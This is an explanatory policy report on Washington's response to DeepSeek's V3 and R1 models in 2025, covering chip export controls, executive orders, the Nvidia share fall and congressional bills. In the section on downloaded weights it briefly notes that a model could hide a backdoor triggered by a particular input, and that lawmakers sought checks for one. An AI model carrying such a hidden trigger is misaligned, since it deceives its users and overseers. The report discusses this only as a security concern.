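# Washington's policy response to DeepSeek's low-cost AI models, 2025–2026

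## DeepSeek's models, the chips behind them and US policy on 20 January 2025

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the best American systems of the time, and DeepSeek said V3's training run cost under $6 million. A week after R1 appeared, US technology shares fell sharply and politicians in Washington began to ask what had gone wrong. In this report, "DeepSeek shock" refers to that market and political reaction.

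Over the next two years, US officials and legislators changed the rules on selling AI chips to China, moved to keep DeepSeek off government devices, and promoted data centres and American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They also talked to Beijing about AI. DeepSeek was part of the argument for many of these measures, but some were under way before R1 came out and others had separate causes. Distinguishing between them requires knowing what DeepSeek had built, which chips it had used, and what US policy already was on the day R1 was released.

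Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. The Stanford researcher Charles Mok writes in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that Liang had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand since 2021, and that an earlier DeepSeek model set off a price war among Chinese AI firms in 2024.

### How V3 and R1 save computing

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts text one token, roughly a word fragment, at a time. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, using trillions of tokens and thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token, so a bigger model takes proportionally more computation to train and run.

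V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the network consists of small sub-networks, the "experts". For each token, the model scores every expert and runs only the eight with the highest scores, plus a shared part that always runs. A few experts may then receive most of the tokens while the chips that hold the others sit idle. To address this, DeepSeek's engineers added a small correction to each expert's score. The correction falls after a training step in which the expert received too many tokens and rises after one in which it received too few.

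V3 also does most of its heavy arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the previously usual 16-bit ones. Halving the bits doubles the theoretical speed and saves memory, but it introduces rounding errors that can spoil a long training run. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that an extreme value would distort only the others in its block, and kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that of a 16-bit run.

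V3 also reduces the memory needed for attention. As a model writes, it refers back to all the earlier tokens and stores numbers for each, and in a long conversation these numbers take up much of a chip's memory. V3 stores a short compressed version and expands it when needed. This helps mainly after training, when the company serves the model to users.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip whose connections to other chips were deliberately slowed to comply with US export rules. Because V3's experts were spread over many machines, exchanging data would have taken the chips about as long as computing. To reduce the delay, DeepSeek wrote scheduling software that does both at once, reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

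R1 starts from the base version of V3. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained it to reason through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results without showing it how to reach them. For each problem in mathematics or programming the model writes 16 answers. Simple rules check them: the final number matches or it does not, the code passes its tests or fails. The algorithm then gives each answer a score relative to its group:

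score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The fewer the right answers, the higher each one scores. The older standard method needs a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. Comparing answers within the group makes that network unnecessary.

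A trial version that DeepSeek trained in this way alone, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. Its reasoning grew longer during training without its being told to do so, but was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable worked examples and further rounds of training, partly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

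In January 2025, R1 was close to the best models, but not ahead of them overall. It scored 79.8% on the same examination, against 79.2% for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It was behind o1 on doctoral-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on one programming test (53.3% to 61.7%), and far behind on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%). Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote them, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025 in the ranking that corrects for style.

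DeepSeek also released R1's parameters under the MIT licence, as Yasir Atalan noted in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the model. DeepSeek released six smaller models with it, trained on R1's outputs using a technique called distillation. Microsoft and Nvidia soon offered R1 to customers. A government can block DeepSeek's app, which sends user data to servers in China, but blocking it does not affect copies of the model already running on American machines.

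### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known number of the episode, a training cost of $5,576,000, comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The main training run took 2,664,000 H800 hours, where one hour means one chip working for one hour. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2,788,000 hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

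The 2,664,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's main training run are believable. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 would have needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated 16-bit speed, which is ordinary for a well-run training job. The run would have taken about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, consistent with the company's report of less than two months.

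The dollar figure covers much less than most people assumed. DeepSeek stated in the same passage that it left out earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure is rent multiplied by hours, it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, thousands of which DeepSeek had bought outright rather than renting by the hour from a cloud company, as Mok pointed out. The total of these omitted costs is unknown. Mok collected some outside guesses, including one from unnamed experts who told Reuters that the whole investment could have exceeded $1 billion, but found no substantive evidence against the company's own claim. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one covers a single successful run, while the larger one includes the cost of building a company that can carry one out. In January 2025, many people compared the smaller figure with the capital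 budgets of American firms, which cover far more than a single run.

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 at the time, so the figure reported around the world as R1's cost was V3's. The first estimate for R1 came in September 2025, in a paper in the journal *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. According to the revised version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to produce training examples. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours costs $294,000.

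This figure, too, covers only the last stage. It excludes the cost of training V3, R1's base model, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported. It also excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used Nvidia's older A100 chips. The two published sums add up to $5.87 million for the final runs behind R1. Teaching V3 to reason cost about a twentieth as much as training V3 itself, so any laboratory that already had a strong base model could afford to try the same.

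### How US chip controls work

An export control is a US rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad without government permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. The rules apply to Nvidia's chips even though the chips are made in Taiwan, because they depend on American design and technology.

BIS restricts sales mainly in two ways. It can require a licence for every sale of a product to a given country, or it can put a buyer on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations that may not receive US goods and technology without a licence. BIS has required licences for sales of the fastest AI chips to China since October 2022, and its policy was to presume refusal. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in January 2025, so what it could lawfully buy depended on the chip.

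BIS uses a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. In simplified form, TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 990 × 16 = 15,840, which is above the threshold of 4,800.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if both it and its connections to other chips were fast. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers. It was as fast as the H100, the company's leading chip at the time, but its connections were less than half as fast. Even so, Tom's Hardware reported that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on H800s without significant problems.

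The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped connection speed as a test, as the National Law Review explained, and the H800 immediately needed a licence. The rule also added a test for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without this test, the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit, to match one restricted chip. A lower set of limits covers mid-range chips, such as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS included these because chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

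Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold at which a chip of its density would need a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. In January 2025 Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely in China.

The table compares the four chips. The H200's numbers come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The H100 has the same processing performance as the H200, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, and the H100's memory bandwidth comes from SemiAnalysis. The H800 and H20 entries are derived from those chips' rated specifications.

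| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Sale to China in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 3.4 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 3.4 | Licence needed since late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | No licence needed |
| H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | Licence needed |

Neither of the two tests in the 2023 rule covers memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its own memory. Training depends mostly on processing speed. Running a finished model for users (inference) depends much more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read a large part of the model again for each new token. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but 15% of its processing performance, so it is good for serving a model like V3 but poor for training one. Reasoning models such as R1 generate thousands of tokens before they answer, which made chips suited to inference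 more useful just as R1 came out.

Analysts disagreed about what DeepSeek's hardware showed about export controls. Atalan at CSIS argued that R1 showed the controls cannot stop innovation, and that more targeted restrictions should replace blanket ones. Mok thought the controls were slow to take effect rather than failing, since DeepSeek had bought H800s before the 2023 rule closed the gap and named computing power as its main constraint. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) supported parts of both views, arguing that DeepSeek had used gaps and delays in the controls to get its chips, and that outside constraints had also pushed it towards methods that richer firms neglected.

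The dates support Mok. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that DeepSeek had received the H800s used for R1 before the restrictions took effect. V3 and R1 are therefore evidence about the 2022 rule, which allowed the H800, but not much about how well the 2023 rule worked. They also show how slowly a chip ban works. Chips remain usable for years after the last legal delivery, and more than a year after BIS restricted the H800, DeepSeek used it to produce a model near the frontier. Anyone who wanted tighter controls in early 2025 could point to the H20s still going to China and argue that they would likewise delay the effect of a later ban.

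### Policy on the day R1 appeared

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Within hours he revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI safety, issued on 30 October 2023. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government under the Defense Production Act (Defense One, 2024) and had given federal agencies a long list of tasks.

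By January 2025 the agencies had finished most of those tasks. The major piece still in force was the duty to report on new models before release, according to the Associated Press report *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025). It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. The revocation therefore removed an obligation from the largest US developers that would not have covered a model like V3 even if an American company had built it.

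DeepSeek had no part in the decision to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, a year before V3 came out, Trump had promised to "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" on the first day of a new term, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform the following July, calling the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revokes the order in one line of a list of 78 Biden-era actions. The reasons given at the top of that document are diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, with no mention of China or competition in AI.

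On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register (2025) printed a week later. The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan, and required them to identify everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI.

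This second order came about a month after V3's release, three days after R1's and four days before share prices fell. Its wording makes it unlikely that anyone in the White House had DeepSeek in mind, though the timing alone cannot rule that out. The order mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, and O'Brien and Parvini traced its phrase about human flourishing to the campaign's promise to cancel Biden's policy. The administration was already pursuing acceleration, meaning policy to speed up the building and use of AI, before the shock.

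That course was still largely undecided. Eric Gastfriend, who led the non-profit group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the order of 23 January a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy. The White House had just announced Stargate, a private data-centre project, but Trump had not yet taken a position on chip exports to China. He had also inherited the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation from the same month that limited chip sales to most of the world. DeepSeek could more easily influence these unsettled matters than the safety order, which had already been revoked.

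By the time Biden left office, American and Chinese officials had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and had issued no joint statement afterwards. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement without a treaty or any means of checking compliance. Neither of Trump's January orders provided for a second meeting on AI.

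## The Nvidia share fall and the first reactions in Washington

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any other company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell by more than 3%. The Dow Jones index of large established firms finished the day higher (Channels TV, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares*, 2025), so investors were mostly selling companies tied to AI rather than American shares in general.

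Growing public attention is a likelier trigger for the fall in Nvidia's shares than new technical information. V3's $5.6 million training cost had already been public for a month and R1 for a week. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store over the weekend of 25 and 26 January, according to International Business Times' *Trump Says DeepSeek AI Should Be 'Wake Up Call'* (2025), and Monday was the next trading day.

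Nvidia's shares rose about 9% on Tuesday, as Mok reported, recovering a little under half of the loss. A full recovery would have taken a rise of about 20%, because the shares were starting from a lower price. In July 2025, within six months of the fall, Nvidia became the first company to reach a market value of $4 trillion, according to Brookings' *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase*. It had been worth about $3.5 trillion before the fall, based on the figures for 27 January.

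### Would cheaper training mean fewer chips?

The simplest reason to sell was that a developer who needs a tenth of the computing to build a good model also needs a tenth of the chips. The same reasoning applied to electricity. Utilities, gas producers and small reactor companies had been counting on data centres as customers, and Axios' *DeepSeek shakes up the energy-AI equation* (2025) described their demand forecasts as newly uncertain.

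Robert Trager of Oxford University gave the journalist David Meyer a different explanation in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). Trager thought investors had concluded that a "fast follower" could capture much of the gain from AI by imitating the leaders cheaply. In that case, spending ten times as much to be first would be a poor investment, however many people used AI. He added that nobody yet knew whether this was true.

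Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered the first worry on the day of the fall. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote on social media, predicting that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient (Planet Money, *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox*, 2025). The Jevons paradox is the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can raise total consumption of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would lead factories to install more engines.

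Whether it does depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, e: when the price falls by 1%, use rises by about e%. If e stays constant, use is proportional to price^(−e). Spending is price multiplied by use, so it is proportional to price^(1−e). When the price falls tenfold, spending therefore changes by a factor of

10^(e−1)

| Elasticity e | Use of AI after a tenfold price fall | Spending on AI |
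|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a tenth |
| 0.7 | 5 times as much | halves |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | doubles |

If AI gets cheaper because each task needs a tenth as much computing, and chip prices stay the same, the last column also gives the change in the number of chips needed. In that case, Nvidia sells more chips only if e is greater than 1.

Much of the reassurance investors heard that week did not address this condition. Nadella predicted more use of AI, but use rises in every row of the table except the first, including the row where spending halves. Bank of America analysts likewise forecast faster "adoption and usage" by businesses, in a note quoted by Fortune (2025). The economist Nouriel Roubini made the stronger claim that demand for computing itself would rise massively, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI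 debate* (2025), and Morgan Stanley energy analysts saw "multiple indications" that the paradox applied to computing costs. Others were unconvinced. The Economist's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* noted that the idea was comforting Silicon Valley executives. Microsoft, which rents out computing power, had an obvious interest in the idea being true.

Nvidia's big customers went on to spend more, so investors who sold its shares because they expected quick cutbacks were wrong. Meta's capital expenditure rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, and Alphabet's from about $53 billion to about $91 billion, according to their annual results.

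However, these totals do not show that e is greater than 1. The formula assumes that only the price changes, but in 2025 the models also improved, which makes people want more AI at any given price. Companies were also competing with one another and building data centres for customers they hoped to have later, so their spending reflected expected as well as current demand. Some of the increase was planned before investors reacted to DeepSeek. On 24 January, three days before the share fall, Meta announced that it would spend up to $65 billion that year, a plan that already included as much as four-fifths of its increase. We also cannot tell from the total what Meta would have spent if V3 and R1 had never appeared.

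The Jevons argument also does not refute Trager's point. Demand for computing could grow enormously, which would help Nvidia at least for a while, even as companies like OpenAI that pay to develop the most advanced models lose customers to cheaper imitators.

### Trump's wake-up call

Trump spoke to House Republicans in Miami about an hour and a half after the market closed on 27 January. Most newspapers quoted his remark that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which he said needed to concentrate on winning. The official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025), shows that he spent more of the passage welcoming the news. He said nobody really knew whether the reports of a cheaper method were true, but if they were, American companies would use it too: "instead of spending billions and billions, you'll spend less".

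Like the investors who sold Nvidia shares, Trump expected companies to get "the same result" for less money, but he welcomed it. This is the first row of the table, where use stays the same and spending falls to a tenth. The investors feared that outcome because they owned shares in the company selling the chips, whereas Trump was thinking of the buyers. Days earlier, though, he had backed the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and nothing in the speech suggested that it should now be smaller.

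Some early accounts linked DeepSeek to Trump's threat, elsewhere in the same speech, to put tariffs of up to 100% on foreign-made chips. The law firm Mintz, in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*, treated the threat as a first sign of how he would respond to the company. The transcript does not support this. Trump raised chip tariffs well before mentioning DeepSeek, together with tariffs on medicines and steel, and said the aim was to bring factories back to the United States. The tariffs would also have worked against cheaper AI. Trager told Meyer that they were in "clear tension" with the administration's plans for data centres, which would have to pay more for their chips.

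On 7 February a reporter asked Trump in the Oval Office whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security. "No," Trump answered, adding that AI would be much less expensive than people had thought, which was "a very good development, not a bad development" (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*, 2025). The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open trade in technology, took the answer as a sign that the president might put commerce ahead of security in AI policy, and asked whether Congress would go along.

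Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, had already warned Meyer in January against reading too much into the president's good mood. He said the government's national security officials had not yet spoken and would be less pleased than people interested in the technology itself. By then, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering limits on sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

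### Sacks and the repeal of Biden's order

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, used DeepSeek to defend the president's decision to rescind Biden's executive order on AI safety. In an X post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO". He argued that the order had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same to its own.

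China does regulate AI, as Meyer pointed out. According to Mok, Chinese companies must carry out security reviews and obtain approval before they launch a product, and its answers must not violate "core socialist values". These rules are largely about political control, so they do not match the Biden order closely, but requiring approval before launch is a heavier burden than the American duty to report test results.

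Sacks also had little evidence that the order had slowed anyone. OpenAI released o1, the model R1 was catching up with, while the order was in force. The day after the share fall, Sacks said the American lead was three to six months, in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. American companies might have been further ahead without the order, but R1 showed only that Chinese engineers were good and had enough chips.

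In July 2026 Sacks repeated his argument against AI regulation, this time about Kimi K3, another Chinese model, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was now opposing a proposal from the American AI company Anthropic to let the government block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. The argument can be made about any good Chinese model and against any proposed safety rule, so it does not depend much on what DeepSeek did.

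### The first statements from Congress

Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, spoke on the day of the fall. In remarks that the Congressional Record printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he repeated a comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch alarmed Americans and started the space race. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump ally, had been describing DeepSeek as AI's "Sputnik moment". Schumer also referred to "today's announcement" from China, although DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier.

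Schumer returned to the subject the next day in a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He argued that if America fell behind China in AI, it would fall behind "everywhere", in the economy, the armed forces, science and education. The greater danger, he said, was that China might be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Schumer asked Republicans to join in passing laws and making investments, but named no bill or sum. He also said DeepSeek was "precisely why" AI had been a priority in the previous Congress.

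Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said Biden's AI policies had "impeded" American leadership for four years, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). The communications firm FGS Global listed Cruz, Schumer and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, among the senators who responded to DeepSeek by stressing that America must lead in AI. Leaders of both parties could agree on that goal because it didn't commit them to any specific policy.

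Two other senators doubted the news. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as the company said. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had heard that China might be lying, but thought it was also possible that DeepSeek had found a technique that needed fewer chips and less electricity.

Cornyn thought DeepSeek's open release could be "good news" because American companies could build on the technology if it was real. But Warner saw security concerns in the release, though he conceded that it could not be undone. He wanted to keep China from obtaining the most advanced American models. When asked about the chip export rules, he said he had "some ideas on some changes".

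Most of the House Republicans Mintz quoted were more combative. Speaker Mike Johnson accused China of stealing intellectual property and called its progress in AI a serious threat, but left the response to the president. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, wanted export controls strengthened quickly. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House's work on AI, said companies needed clarity about federal policy. Mintz found no sign at the time that Congress would speed up AI legislation.

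Most of these people drew a conclusion from DeepSeek that they already held or that suited their position. Schumer had been working on AI legislation since the previous Congress, and Cruz and Sacks were attacking Biden's policies. Their statements are good evidence that DeepSeek had become useful in arguments about AI, but weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind. Of the senators' statements, Warner's remark about changing the export rules is the most likely to reflect DeepSeek's influence, because it concerned a decision that had not yet been made and responded to what DeepSeek had done with its chips.

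### Who invoked Jevons

None of these first statements by Trump, Sacks or members of Congress mentioned Jevons or argued that cheaper AI would increase the demand for chips. A legislator or official may have done so in a hearing or in private. A technology executive, banks and economists made the argument publicly that week, to defend companies' investment plans and share prices rather than a government policy.

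Some politicians reached a conclusion that fits the Jevons argument, that the country should keep building. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Bloomberg Government that the United States was on the right track and needed incentives "to keep building". In March, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an energy conference in Houston that electricity was the only way to "win the AI arms race with China", as The Star's *Energy bosses shrug off DeepSeek to focus on powering AI boom* (2025) reported. Both men argued from rivalry with China and made no claim about how buyers respond to lower prices.

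The rivalry argument is useful to politicians because it works at any value of e. If DeepSeek's methods let every chip do more, and both countries can use them, the country with more chips and power still has the greater capacity. Itamar Friedman, who runs an Israeli software company and used to work at Alibaba, told Meyer something similar. He said that efficiency gains eventually run out, and then anyone who wants more work done needs scale. But the argument sets no limit on how much to build, whereas an estimate of demand would at least give a utility some idea of how many power stations it could pay for.

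On 5 March, a House energy subcommittee held a hearing on electricity supply. DeepSeek had "complicated the outlook" for how much investment AI would require, according to Mintz's *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers* (2025). Four experts testified that demand for power was growing, partly because of data centres. Members of both parties asked about this growth but gave no indication that they were preparing a specific bill to increase supply.

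## Bills, device bans and congressional inquiries in 2025

Government security offices acted against DeepSeek before Congress did. On 24 January 2025, three days before Nvidia's shares fell, the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek's models for any purpose. Legislators introduced their first bill on 29 January. None of the main bills aimed at DeepSeek became law on its own, but in December 2025 Congress included a ban covering the armed forces and intelligence agencies in the annual defence act.

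### The app and the downloaded model

DeepSeek offers two products with different risks. The app and website send every question to DeepSeek's servers in China. Someone who downloads R1's parameters, also called weights, can run the model on their own machine and keep their questions there. An American cloud company can also run the model, in which case the questions go to that company.

Running the weights locally keeps user data off DeepSeek's servers, but the model retains whatever political slant it acquired in training. It might also contain a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it, and nobody can reliably find one by inspecting billions of weights. In August 2025 a group of lawmakers asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese open models such as R1 for "potential backdoors or vulnerabilities", according to the Office of Senator Husted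 (2025).

### The agency and state bans

Most early bans applied to the app. Wiley Rein's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers A Wide U.S. Policy Response* (2025) listed NASA, the Pentagon and the Navy among the federal bodies that had acted by March, and Virginia, Texas and New York among the states.

| Body | Date in 2025 | Form of the ban | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 24 January | Email to staff, citing existing Navy policy on generative AI | Any use, for work or personal tasks |
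| House of Representatives | By 30 January | Notice from the Chief Administrative Officer | Official use, including installing the app on House devices |
| NASA | 31 January | Memo from the chief AI officer | DeepSeek products and services on NASA devices or with NASA data |
| Texas | 31 January | Governor's order | The app on state devices |
| New York | 10 February | Governor's directive | The app on state-managed devices and networks |
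| Virginia | 11 February | Executive Order 46 | The app on state devices and networks |
| Commerce Department | By 17 March | Emails to staff | DeepSeek apps and websites on government devices |

These bans needed no new law. Federal information security law already makes the head of each agency responsible for its computers, the House's administrative officer manages its devices, and governors direct their states' technology offices. In Texas, a 2023 law banning TikTok on government devices also lets the governor add other apps. Officials could issue the bans quickly because they already controlled government equipment, but that control didn't extend to private citizens and companies, who remained free to use DeepSeek. A later official could withdraw the bans just as easily.

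The Navy and NASA used wording broad enough to cover a downloaded copy of the model. The New York and Virginia bans named the application, and Commerce's emails concerned apps and websites, so an employee who ran R1's weights on an isolated computer would arguably not have violated any of them.

On 3 March, Representatives Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to state governors asking them to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Texas, New York and Virginia had done so weeks earlier. Oklahoma followed later in March, and Kansas did so by statute in April.

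### Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, two days after the share fall. His announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), presented it as a response to DeepSeek. The bill went much further than any device ban, with three sets of prohibitions:

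- **Trade.** From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, or export any to China.
- **Research.** American citizens, permanent residents, companies and universities could not do AI research in China or together with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. They could not pass information about AI research to or from one either.
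- **Finance.** After a year, they could not own a stake in certain Chinese AI companies or lend to them.

Under the bill's text, the financial ban would cover only companies that work on AI and also either support China's military or surveillance or are involved in human rights abuses. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described the ban more broadly, as covering companies that meet any one of these conditions.

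The definitions, by contrast, were very broad. Artificial intelligence meant any software "that uses computation as whole or part of a system" to make or aid decisions, which would include an ordinary spreadsheet. They also covered any technology that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities.

A company that broke the research ban could pay up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million. Both would also lose their federal contracts, grants and licences, and could receive no federal funding for five years. The bill would also make the research offence grounds for deporting non-citizens. Violations of the trade ban would carry the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, according to TechSpot, allow a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

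The technology publication 404 Media reported the prison term under the headline *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. Critics reasoned that downloading a model made in China counts as importing it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China about AI. Ben Brooks, an AI researcher at Harvard, called it "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI", according to Futurism.

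The critics' reading is plausible but not certain, because the bill defines "export" but not "importation" and would have left the details to Commerce Department regulations. Violators would face prison only if they acted wilfully, which in American criminal law usually means knowing that the act is illegal. Civil fines would not require wilfulness, so someone who downloaded R1 without having heard of the law could still be fined.

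Hawley's bill posed a clearer risk to research. Existing export rules mostly exempt software and findings that anyone can obtain, but the bill had no such exemption. An American who emailed a draft machine-learning paper to a colleague at a Beijing university would have been transferring research information to China. A company that posted an open-weight model online, where Chinese users could download it, might have been exporting AI technology, so the bill could have obstructed American open models as well as Chinese ones.

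When Hawley introduced the bill, it had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the House. In July 2026, the bill-tracking site PolicySoup still listed it in the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### The bills on government use

Proposals limited to the government's own systems drew support from both parties. Gottheimer, LaHood and 16 other members introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) in the House on 7 February. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and the Republicans Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced the Senate version on 27 February. The bills would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove DeepSeek, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers.

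The proposed ban was modeled on the ban on TikTok on federal devices, which President Biden had signed in December 2022, as GZERO Media noted. That approach suits an app better than a set of model weights. The House bill applied to "the DeepSeek application" and to successor applications or services from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. It did not mention downloaded models. The clause on successors may also have had a gap, because DeepSeek's official owner is a separate firm, Ningbo Cheng'en, according to CyberScoop.

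Moolenaar's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), introduced in June, would also have covered model weights. It would have required a federal purchasing council to list any AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", whether an agency used it through an app or ran it on its own machines. Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters led the Senate version, and the countries covered were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, had made a similar proposal in a letter on 29 January, which suggested barring federal purchases of AI based on Chinese models and asked for controls on the H20.

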